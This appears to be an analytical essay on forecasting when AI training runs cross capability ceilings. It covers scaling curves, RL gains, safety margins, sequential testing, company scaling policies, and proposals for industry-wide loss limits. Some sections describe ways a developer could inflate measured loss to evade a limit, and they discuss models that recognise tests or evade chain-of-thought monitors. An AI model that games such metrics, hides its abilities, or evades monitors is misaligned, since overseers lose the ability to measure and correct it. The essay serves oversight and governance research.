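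The number A matters most for a ceiling because it limits how far RL can take the model, but early data contain the least information about it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* points out that the curve usually flattens only late in training, later than most RL runs with a limited compute budget can reach.

Khatri's curve is also hard to use before pretraining, because its constants depend on the base model. The survey reports that a mixture-of-experts model labeled 17B×16 matched and then overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer can fit the curve early in the target model's own RL, but by then it has paid for the pretraining. To forecast sooner, it would have to run RL on several models from its model ladder and extrapolate A, B and C_mid to the size of the target, each with its own error.

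The developer could instead run RL on a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining. This gives an RL curve for a model of the right size, though one weaker than the finished base model. If the RL continued well past the steep part of the curve, the copy's plateau would be a conservative, low estimate of the target model's plateau.

Khatri's held-out problems also came from the same source as the training problems. A test for a capability ceiling normally draws on a different source, and the developer should keep it that way, because training on the test's own tasks would invalidate it. So the forecaster must also predict the test score from the pass rate on training-like problems, and the relation between the two may change during training.

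New training tasks also complicate the forecast. The survey reports that when a model trained on mathematics and code together, its progress in each subject still followed an S-curve, which is encouraging for a developer who fixes the mixture in advance. But engineers can add new environments (simulated settings in which an agent practices, such as an office computer or a software project) at any point, and a curve fitted before the addition contains no evidence about them. If the model has leveled off at 60% on the old tasks, training on the new ones could still raise its score on the test used for the ceiling. As with the pretraining recipe, the developer has to list the environments when it registers the forecast and make a new forecast if the list changes.

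### The invented run after reinforcement learning

The formulas for the run of 10^26 operations predicted a score of 63%, but for the base model. The simplest way to include RL is to assume that it shifts the S-curve, so that a model reaches any given score at a higher task loss than before. Suppose RL moves the midpoint of the curve from 1.68 to 1.73:

| Training compute | Task loss | Score before RL | Score after RL |
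|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.035 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10^23 | 1.905 | 1% | 3% |
| 10^24 | 1.801 | 8% | 19% |
| 10^25 | 1.718 | 32% | 56% |
| 10^26 | 1.653 | 63% | 82% |

The model now crosses the 50% ceiling at about 7.0×10^24 operations, or 7% of the planned compute, instead of 3.6×10^25. A developer who relied on the first column of scores might cut the run to a tenth of its size and expect to finish well under the ceiling, at 32%, but the finished model would score 56%.

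In the checkpoint tests, a branch made a quarter of the way through the run scored about 45% on the base model's curve, which looked safe, but it would score about 69% after full RL.

The developer can estimate the shift from its previous models. If the last model solved 30% of the tasks before RL and 54% after, its odds of solving a task rose by a factor of about 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, and dividing that by the steepness of the curve, 20, gives a shift of 0.05. The score before RL should come from a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model, as in the checkpoint tests.

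One earlier model is weak evidence of the size of the shift, and the next course of RL will probably be larger or better. If the shift could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, the predicted score rises from 76% at the low end to 87% at the high end, and the crossing point falls from 1.3×10^25 to 3.9×10^24 operations. With a standard deviation of 0.04 for the predicted loss, as before, and 0.03 for the shift, the probability of exceeding the ceiling is about 94%, compared with 75% without RL. RL could also change the steepness of the curve, which these figures do not include.

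The extra uncertainty makes little difference in this example, since the model almost certainly crosses the ceiling either way, but it matters much more for a smaller run. With 5×10^24 operations, the base model would score 23% and the finished model 44%, just under the ceiling. A second course of RL that moved the midpoint by another 0.03 would raise the score to 59%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 differ in roughly this way. The developer would need a new forecast before that second course, even though pretraining had ended months earlier and the loss had not changed.

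## Setting the safety margin and the testing schedule

To turn a forecast into a decision, the developer compares the chance that the model will exceed the ceiling with the chance it has agreed to accept. It needs four inputs:

- the forecast distribution, which is the predicted task loss together with a standard error (the typical size of the forecast's mistakes);
- the tolerated chance of crossing the ceiling, which the developer fixes before it sees the forecast;
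- the gain it expects from post-training;
- the interval between tests, measured by how much training compute grows from one test to the next.

The estimate of the post-training gain has to come from tests similar to those that define the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already came close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but fell far short of them on hard mathematics.

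### From a tolerated chance to a largest run

Earlier calculations for the invented run assumed that the error in the predicted final task loss had a standard deviation of 0.04. Suppose the developer has since checked its past forecasts and found a standard error of 0.03. The predicted task loss at 10^26 operations is 1.653, and the base model crosses the 50% ceiling when its loss falls below 1.68. The gap is 0.9 standard errors, so if errors follow a bell curve, the planned run has about an 82% chance of crossing the ceiling.

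To keep that probability at 5%, the predicted loss has to stay 1.645 standard errors above the crossing point:

1.68 + 1.645 × 0.03 = 1.729

According to the loss formula, a run reaches this loss at about 7.1×10^24 operations, a fifth of the 3.6×10^25 at which the point forecast crosses the ceiling. The predicted score at the limit is 27%, so the safety margin is 23 points.

RL lowers the limit further. With the assumed shift of 0.05 in the midpoint of the S-curve, the predicted loss has to stay above 1.779. That allows 1.7×10^24 operations, about a twentieth of 3.6×10^25.

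| Tolerated chance of crossing | Largest run, base model | Largest run, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6×10^25 | 7.0×10^24 |
| 20% | 1.5×10^25 | 3.4×10^24 |
| 10% | 1.0×10^25 | 2.3×10^24 |
| 5% | 7.1×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 |
| 1% | 3.9×10^24 | 1.0×10^24 |

The last column treats the RL shift as known. If the shift also has a standard error of 0.03, the combined standard error is 0.042, and at a tolerated chance of 5% the run can use only about 1.0×10^24 operations, or 1% of the planned amount.

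Better forecasts therefore benefit the developer greatly. Halving the standard error of the loss to 0.015 would raise the base model's limit from 7.1×10^24 to 1.6×10^25. The limit also depends heavily on how the developer estimates the standard error.

### Where the standard error should come from

The scatter of the small runs around the fitted curve is usually too small to serve as the safety margin, though it is the easiest number to use. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted Hoffmann's formula to five published collections of training runs, then refitted it without the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute. On a large collection called Farseer, the typical error was 0.9% of the loss for runs used in the fit and 2.2% for the runs left out. The error was also larger for the left-out runs in three of the other four collections. The exception was a collection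 in which models train repeatedly on the same text, which the formula describes badly anyway.

A developer who used the smaller Farseer error as its standard error would choose a limit that it believed gave a 5% chance of crossing the ceiling. If the larger error were the correct one, the actual chance would be about 25%.

Refitting the curve to random samples of the same runs doesn't solve the problem. Bryant and Liu point out that this measures how much the curve moves, not how far a new run will land from it, and it misses any consistent error from using the wrong formula. They recommend testing the method on the developer's own past:

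1. Sort the finished runs by compute and fit the formula to the cheapest 40%.
2. Predict the losses of the more expensive runs and record each error.
3. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, stopping once it passes 85%.
4. Find the range that leaves out the most extreme 5% of errors at each end, and apply it to the new forecast.

For a ceiling, the only errors that matter are those where a model turns out better than predicted, so this range corresponds to a tolerated 5% chance of exceeding the ceiling. The method doesn't assume a bell curve, but it needs at least 19 recorded errors to set a 5% limit at one end. Small runs can supply that many, but frontier runs can't, since even OpenAI's published loss record covers only 13 base models.

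A developer with few large forecasts can assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve and widen the margin to allow for the short record. With five past errors averaging around zero, the standard correction (Student's t-distribution) raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.015. This lowers the limit for the invented run from 7.1×10^24 to 5.1×10^24 operations.

Training more small models may not narrow the range much. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 95% intervals for benchmark scores, and nearly all of them contained the real score. Their width came mainly from unexplained variation in the scores, and less from uncertainty in the fitted constants.

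The developer should also score its past forecasts of the finished models' test results, because the standard error of 0.03 covers only the loss.

### Runs outside the record

Past errors are a fair guide only if the new run resembles the old ones, but the target run is usually the largest yet. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows how uncertainty in the exponent makes a forecast less precise the further it extrapolates. Suppose the true exponent in the invented loss formula differs from 0.10 by 0.005. The predicted loss above the floor would be off by about 1% after a tenfold extrapolation, 3.5% after a thousandfold one, and 6% after a hundred-thousandfold one. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this error.

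An unfamiliar training recipe can affect prediction error more than how far the prediction extrapolates. Hu and colleagues found that S-curves based on loss made errors about four times as large on model families unlike those used to fit them. Even doubling the standard error, to 0.06, would cut the limit in the example from 7.1×10^24 to 1.8×10^24 operations.

A sudden jump breaks the calculation differently, because a bell curve treats large errors as almost impossible. Extending the old trend in the data that Cotra and Denain analyzed would have put OpenAI's loss in November 2026 about 0.10 too high. With a standard error of 0.03, a bell curve puts the chance of an error at least that large in the dangerous direction at about one in 2,300. Yet Epoch AI's capability index had already broken from its trend in 2024. Both breaks were in trends over time, and a model ladder trained with the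 new recipe might have revealed part of the change in advance. Still, they are a reason to distrust very small probabilities from a bell curve.

The developer can include the chance of a capability jump in its forecast. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance to an unforeseen improvement that lowers the final task loss by an extra 0.10. The chance that a run of 7.1×10^24 operations crosses the ceiling then rises from 5% to 14%. To get back to 5%, the developer has to shrink the run to 1.7×10^24 operations.

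The 10% is the weak point, because nobody can estimate it well from a couple of past breaks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests of existing models cannot predict discontinuous progress, so they don't supply the figure either. The developer can therefore leave room for a jump it has thought of, at a large sacrifice, but it can't calculate a margin that covers every jump.

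### How far a run can go between tests

The developer can start training with a provisional limit, test a checkpoint when the run reaches it, and then calculate a new limit. If a test at 7.1×10^24 operations confirms the forecast and reduces the standard error to 0.01, the limit rises to about 2.0×10^25, nearly three times the first. Each time the developer sets a limit, it risks an error, so it has to divide the 5% among these decisions. If it allows 5% every time, the total can be much higher.

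Between tests, the developer relies on what *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* calls a "safety buffer", a range of further scaling that it assumes is safe because the last test found no warning signs. Some company policies define this range as a multiple of compute. How large a multiple is safe depends on how quickly the score rises and how close the last result was to the ceiling. The table shows this for the invented run, without RL:

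| Growth in compute between tests | Score at the next test, if the last was 27% | Highest last score that keeps the next at or below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 37% | 40% |
| 4 times | 47% | 30% |
| 6 times | 52% | 25% |
| 10 times | 59% | 19% |

If the developer tests each time compute grows sixfold, the model scores 27%, well below the ceiling, at one test and 52% at the next. It passes the ceiling undetected between the two tests, when compute has grown about fivefold. A fixed interval that is safe early in the run can become unsafe later, so the developer should shorten it as the score rises.

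The last column assumes exact scores and instant results. If compute grows by another 50% while a test is running, a twofold interval becomes threefold, and the highest safe score falls from 40% to 34%. Chance variation on a test of 200 tasks lowers it by another 5 or 6 points. The developer would then have to pause at a measured score of about 29%.

Frequent testing also helps less if the tests themselves miss abilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this by ranking dangers on a scale of severity, y. Tests can reveal only abilities that a model has, so the highest level they detect is a lower bound on its true level, y_t. The chance of noticing that the model has passed a threshold y* is:

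chance of detection = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t

The function r describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. When the model crosses the threshold, the integral is zero, so the chance of detection is also zero. If severity is a score out of 100 and r is 0.1 per point, the developer has a 39% chance of having noticed by the time the model is 5 points over the threshold, and an 86% chance by the time it is 20 points over.

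These numbers are invented, and Bova and colleagues don't fit their model to real tests. Their model still shows that running the same weak tests more often may not remove the delay in detection. They recommend dividing effort between tests near the AI's estimated current ability and harder tests, because without the harder ones the AI can cross the ceiling unnoticed for a long time.

### Why repeated looks need a correction

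Each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer stops the run whenever a result exceeds an alarm level that a safe model would exceed by luck 5% of the time. If each test uses fresh tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% after five tests and 40% after ten.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial before it ends. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect, which a naive rule would have stopped a fifth of the way through and declared a success. In simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, uncorrected checking raised a 5% false-alarm rate above 8% with two checks and to 11% with four. These rates are lower than those for fresh tasks because each check in a trial includes all the earlier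 data.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look at the data. For five evenly spaced looks, the Pocock method replaces the standard significance threshold of 0.05 with about 0.016 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it to about 0.04 by the last look. Newer "alpha-spending" methods divide the total allowed false-positive rate among the looks, whose exact timing need not be fixed in advance. Ciolino and colleagues advise researchers to write down the plan before the trial begins.

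A developer can't use these thresholds unchanged, because each checkpoint is a different model and results from an early one can't be pooled with results from a later one. With five tests on fresh tasks, Pocock's threshold of 0.016 would give a false-alarm rate of nearly 8%. To keep the rate at 5%, the developer would need a threshold of about 0.010.

These corrections also protect mainly against stopping too easily. The worse mistake is to continue when the model is already over the ceiling, and requiring stronger evidence before stopping makes that mistake more likely. The developer should therefore assume that the model is over the ceiling until the results show otherwise. Repeated tests then give the model more chances to pass by luck. If a model at the ceiling has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, a developer who tests it up to five times and accepts any pass will let it through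 23% of the time.

A sequential test allows repeated looks at the data without this problem. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* traces the approach to a method for quality control in wartime production, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945. A modern version uses "e-values", which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the assumption being tested, in a game that is fair if the assumption is true.

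In the invented example, the assumption is that the model solves at least 50% of the tasks. The gambler starts with one dollar. Each failed task multiplies the money by 1.2, and each solved task multiplies it by 0.8. If the model solves half the tasks, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, however often the developer checks the total. If the money reaches 20 dollars, the developer can conclude that the checkpoint is below the ceiling.

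A model that solves 27% of the tasks would typically pass after about 41 tasks, while one that solves 40% would need about 149. If the developer plans to test five checkpoints and wants a total error of 5%, it can set the passing threshold at 100 dollars for each checkpoint, which raises the 41 tasks to about 63. Testing this way saves money when the model is well below the ceiling, but the tasks must be a random sample and the results independent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends such methods to audits in which the tester chooses the next case after seeing earlier results.

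### How the costs of the two errors set the tolerated chance

The 5% in these calculations is a choice about costs. Let p be the chance of crossing, M the cost of a missed crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. Going ahead has an expected cost of p × M, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Going ahead is the cheaper choice only if:

p < F/(F + M)

Tolerating a 5% chance therefore means treating a missed crossing as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Zhang's team made a similar choice when it fitted its upper limits on benchmark scores. Its fitting rule penalizes a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, so the curve is meant to lie above 98% of models.

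The tolerated chance of crossing the ceiling depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose a missed crossing does society 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer bears only a tenth of the harm from a missed crossing and all of the harm from a false alarm. The developer would then tolerate a 34% chance, which in the example allows a run of 2.4×10^25 operations, more than three times the limit at 5%. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the tolerated chance.

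False alarms can also do harm outside the company. Larsen and colleagues warn that if a limit holds back training runs but not research, unused improvements pile up. Competitors could steal them, or the developer could use them all at once when the limit ends. Larsen's team still favors a limit, arguing that the backlog makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

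Regulators could instead start from the risk of harm they are willing to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using a limit on risk to help set limits on capability, and the same reasoning can set the tolerated chance of crossing the ceiling. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a run leads to a specified disaster, and estimates that a model over the ceiling would have a 1 in 500 chance of causing one. Ignoring the risk from models below the ceiling, the regulator can tolerate a 5% chance that the run crosses it.

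The estimate of 1 in 500 would be very hard to defend. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the tolerated chance would be 1%, and the limit for the base model would fall from 7.1×10^24 to 3.9×10^24 operations. Doubling the standard error of the forecast instead would lower the limit to 1.8×10^24. In this example, at least, a fivefold disagreement about the harm changes the limit less than a twofold mistake about the accuracy of past forecasts.

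## Stopping rules written or proposed so far, and what they would need

The first written rules for stopping a training run limited how much training compute could grow before the company had to test again. They did not specify an acceptable chance of crossing a ceiling.

### Company policies

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

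To keep that promise, Anthropic had to detect when a model was approaching the next level. It committed to testing for that level's abilities whenever effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method, so that one unit always yields about the same capability. Anthropic also had to design the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level.

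If tests come after every fourfold increase in compute, a sixfold buffer leaves room for compute to grow by another factor of 1.5 while the testers work. In the invented run, before any reinforcement learning, the warning level would be a score of 25%. A model just below that level would score 44% at the next test and reach the 50% ceiling after its compute had grown by another half.

Other companies chose other multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase, and asked for a response plan rather than an automatic halt when a model set off the warning tests. A sixfold increase takes the invented model from 27% to 52%, so DeepMind would have needed warning tests that went off very early.

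The buffer was the first part of its policy that Anthropic had trouble applying. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, kept in its public change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company said it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

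The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques that raise a model's score, such as letting it reason in writing or keeping the best of several answers. This makes a buffer smaller than it looks, because a model that scores 20% without these techniques may score 30% with them. Anthropic judged the effect small. It also finished one round of tests three days late, and responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush.

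The next versions came closer to a stopping rule for a run in progress. They called for informal forecasts of how much further training and better test methods would raise the results before the next round. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level, deleting the weights as a last resort. It would also compare any model still in pretraining with the one it could not yet secure, and pause the run if the new model was at least as capable. This comparison is a form of checkpoint testing that uses the older model's capability as the ceiling.

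Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The new version centers on roadmaps that set out detailed safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. In an April update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification does little to help outsiders predict when a run will stop. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that flexibility is the fundamental principle of the new design and that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

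Outside scrutiny has grown in the meantime. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now request external reviews of the risk reports and approves the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes how the company selects reviewers and what access they get.

A model crosses the policy's threshold for AI research if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that two years of progress at the pace of 2018 to 2024 fit into one. This describes an outcome clearly, but it isn't a test that anyone can run on a checkpoint. In February 2026, shortly before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. A forecaster can't give a useful probability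 of a crossing if the company can't say with confidence whether its finished model has crossed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. This is a stopping rule, but it describes the levels in words, leaves the judgment to the company, and is triggered by abilities a model already has. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 followed incidents, not a forecast that a model would become "Critical".

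### Rules from governments

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for more forecasting than the company policies do. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose risks across the whole market, a company that signs agrees to:

- define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do;
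- estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and explain the assumptions;
- name trigger points for lighter tests over the model's whole life, for example at certain amounts of training compute;
- add a safety margin that allows for the limits of its tests and safeguards;
- go ahead with development only if it finds the risks acceptable.

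Most of what a forecast-based rule needs is here in some form, but each company sets its own tiers and margin and decides for itself what is acceptable. The forecast is also about a date rather than a particular training run. If a company gives a 30% chance of reaching the next tier by the end of 2027, outsiders can eventually score that forecast, but they can't use it to tell whether the run that starts next month will reach that tier.

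In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit also requires a forecast, because the regulator has to judge whether the next model will improve too much on the last. Suppose the limit were 7 points a year on a capability index, about the pace before reasoning models appeared. A regulator who relied on that trend would have allowed o1, although its gain over GPT-4o was almost four times what the limit permitted. The draft would also leave the hardest work, choosing the measure and the permitted rate, to whoever used the power.

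Companies are trying to influence these laws. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

### The proposal for common limits

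In the essay of 22 November that published OpenAI's losses, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits and commit not to cross them. Davidmanheim quotes the passage in full. It has these parts:

1. Surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, so a measure based on loss could serve all companies as a benchmark of general intelligence, however much of the development work AI does.
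2. As the loss falls, today's main ways of checking a model's alignment will work less well, and models will more often know that they are being tested.
3. Companies should therefore agree on how to evaluate such models, and on how to attack one another's arguments that a model is safe, by the time anyone first uses them.
4. They should also set a first limit, based on loss "and other measurements", and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Further limits would follow.

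Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

Altman backed the idea the same day. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while". Mowshowitz reports that Altman also linked it to an accord at the White House in which the companies had agreed to establish safety standards, and that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. A week later, Altman and Brockman added that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin describes their limits as relative to people, and able to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

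Nobody has set a first value or a starting date. According to Stanciuc, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss kept falling at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.80 to 0.70 in about eight months. A limit meant to be in force before OpenAI reaches 0.70 would have to be agreed well before then, because the decision to start a training run comes months before the run reaches its final loss.

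A limit on loss is much easier to forecast against than a ceiling on a test score, because a developer has to make only the first of the three predictions, from compute to loss, which has the best record. If the developer's forecasts had a standard error of 0.018 nats, a margin of 0.03 nats would keep the chance of crossing the limit at 5%. At the recent rate of progress, that margin means waiting about ten weeks, which is short compared with the delay a test-score ceiling would require.

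But whoever sets the limit must still predict which loss goes with which danger, and nobody has shown that they can. Pachocki himself lists four difficulties: the gap between loss and tests that people can act on, comparing companies, progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low the loss can go. Larsen and colleagues are not much troubled by the gap or the unknown minimum loss. They argue that both bear on when to apply a limit, and they think the time to slow down is now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. That reply works for someone who wants to stop at today's loss, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between a limit of 0.75 and one of 0.70.

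### Can companies make the loss look worse?

A limit on loss rewards a developer for having a higher loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lists. One is that a company can avoid the limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training to make the loss worse without making the model worse. oaoage adds that the evaluation format can also change the measured loss.

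Larsen and colleagues give an extreme case. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text that contains one, because the negative logarithm of a probability of zero is infinite. A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.75, and the developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to some character that makes up 1% of the tokens in the test text. Each of those tokens now costs 13.8 nats, and the average loss becomes

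0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.88

That is about the level of GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, on OpenAI's scale. Overconfidence has the same kind of effect. Veličković and colleagues show that a model's loss rises if it becomes more confident without also becoming more accurate.

To catch such tricks, Larsen's team wants outside technical auditors to read the training code and data, and to give the model some extra training that would bring out any ability the company had hidden. A short round of this training would probably undo the trick with the rare character. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, although still easy enough for a company that sets out to sabotage it.

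A limit on loss is hard to apply when a company changes its training method for honest reasons. It might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text, because that works better. The loss on ordinary next-token prediction would then mean something different, and Larsen and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. The limit therefore needs an auditor with deep access and some discretion, so it loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

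### Can one limit apply to every company?

Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's finer tokenizer would make its models appear closer to any fixed limit. Three people at OpenAI replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that an adjustment would not be hard.

They are right about the arithmetic. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a correction that works for any model that assigns probabilities to tokens. It multiplies a model's loss per token by its number of tokens to get the total loss on a text, then divides by the number of tokens another model's tokenizer produces for the same text. In the earlier example of two equally good models, multiplying the lower loss, 0.75, by 1,600/1,300 gives 0.92, which equals the other model's loss.

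This only works if both models read the same text, but each company currently uses its own code. Larsen's team thinks a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. The dataset would have to stay secret, because a company might otherwise train on it or train its models to do badly on it. This objection seems the weakest of the four, but answering it requires an outside body to hold the text and run every company's base models on it.

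### Would the effort move into reinforcement learning?

Loss doesn't measure the capabilities a model gains after pretraining, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网 notes. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asks whether the proposal is meant to permit all post-training.

Larsen and colleagues think this could make the limit ineffective. Existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems without crossing the loss limit. They still favor the proposal, because an incomplete limit can be a first step and companies can add others. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" would allow such additions.

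That answer works less well against Kaplan's version of the objection. He argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk that models act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on loss alone could make things worse. It is unclear how much worse, because Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and companies were already expanding reinforcement learning before any limit on pretraining. A second limit, on the finished model's score, would remove most of the incentive to shift toward reinforcement learning, but that score is hard to forecast.

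### What builds up during a pause

Lorica reports that one of Anthropic's two main worries about a cap on pretraining is the backlog of unused methods that builds up during a pause. In the invented run, the sixfold yearly gain that Ho's team estimated would raise the base model's predicted score from 63% to 80% after a year of waiting. The change is even larger for a small run. The limit of 7.1×10^24 operations, which kept the chance of crossing the ceiling at 5% before reinforcement learning, would allow a model with a predicted score of 52% a year later. A developer that resumed training under its old forecast would then probably exceed the ceiling with a run it believed to be safe.

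Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing down leaves companies with something they could use later. Their own preferred measures would leave companies with spare computing power or finished models they had not yet used. There may also be no sudden jump afterwards if companies lift the limit gradually. They would still support Pachocki's proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

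Stein-Perlman also objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to end the pause, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Pachocki's milestone has this problem. A new monitor can be shown to work only on existing models, but it would be used to justify a model beyond the limit, which may be better at evading it. The milestone therefore requires a forecast of how well the monitor will work on a stronger model, and no such forecast has a track record.

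### What critics would do instead

Stein-Perlman's first choice is a cap on compute, in the form that Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have worked out. It limits the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half of the total goes to serving customers. The procedure has four steps:

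1. The company logs all its computing work, with the user, the type of chip, the hours, the code and the data.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the work into what advances capabilities and what does not, using AI classifiers and people.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects, drawn at random from those it classed as not advancing capabilities.
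4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

The random sample is a fairly strong check. If 5% of the supposedly harmless computing were misclassified, 30 draws weighted by compute would include at least one misclassified project 79% of the time, although the auditor would still have to recognize it from the description. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, such as renting chips elsewhere. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

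A cap of this kind needs no forecast of a test score, and it slows research as well as training, so less unused progress builds up. However, it does not guarantee that any particular model stays under a ceiling. A company that spends 20% of its compute on research will reach the ceiling later, but will still need to know when. A cap on the size of single runs does not guarantee this either. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, because they used less than that.

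Stein-Perlman's second choice is a delay before companies use a new model internally. Amodei has proposed that companies wait for some time after training a model before using it to develop more powerful AI, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short version of this. A delay begins after training, so it works even when the forecast was wrong, but a thief can copy the finished model during the wait.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He wants companies to also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and he thinks these measures would fit well with Amodei's delay. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, and tracking the ability to evade monitoring would help prove that a monitor still works. Kaplan proposes what to track, but each measure would need a threshold before it could stop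 a run.

### A checklist for a workable rule

The failures of these rules, and of the forecasts they would rely on, point to eight requirements:

1. A fixed test, with private tasks and a set agent program, number of attempts and amount of computation. Otherwise the score can change when the model has not.
2. A forecast, registered before the run, that gives the probability that the finished model will exceed the ceiling. The developer makes a new one if it changes the recipe or the training environments.
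3. A margin based on the errors of past forecasts. A fixed multiple of compute ignores how close the last model came.
4. A tester independent of the developer, which bears only part of the harm from a missed crossing.
5. Access to checkpoints for that tester, with enough chips to put a copy through post-training.
6. An automatic consequence. The safest form is a run that stops at its provisional limit unless the tester clears it to go on, since a late result then costs time and does not let the model slip past.
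7. A condition for resuming, stated as precisely as the ceiling itself.
8. Control of the saved weights, so that a model over the ceiling does not stay available to the company that has paid for it.

None of the existing rules or proposals has all eight:

| Requirement | Anthropic, 2023–25 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | EU code, 2025 | Common limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Partly | No | No | No | Partly: loss, but no shared text |
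| Registered forecast | Informal | No | No | Of dates, not runs | No |
| Margin | Sixfold at first, not verified | No | No | Yes, set by the company | No |
| Independent tester | No | Reviews of risk reports | Where feasible | Yes, with exceptions | None named |
| Outside access to checkpoints | No | Planned separately | No | Not required during training | No |
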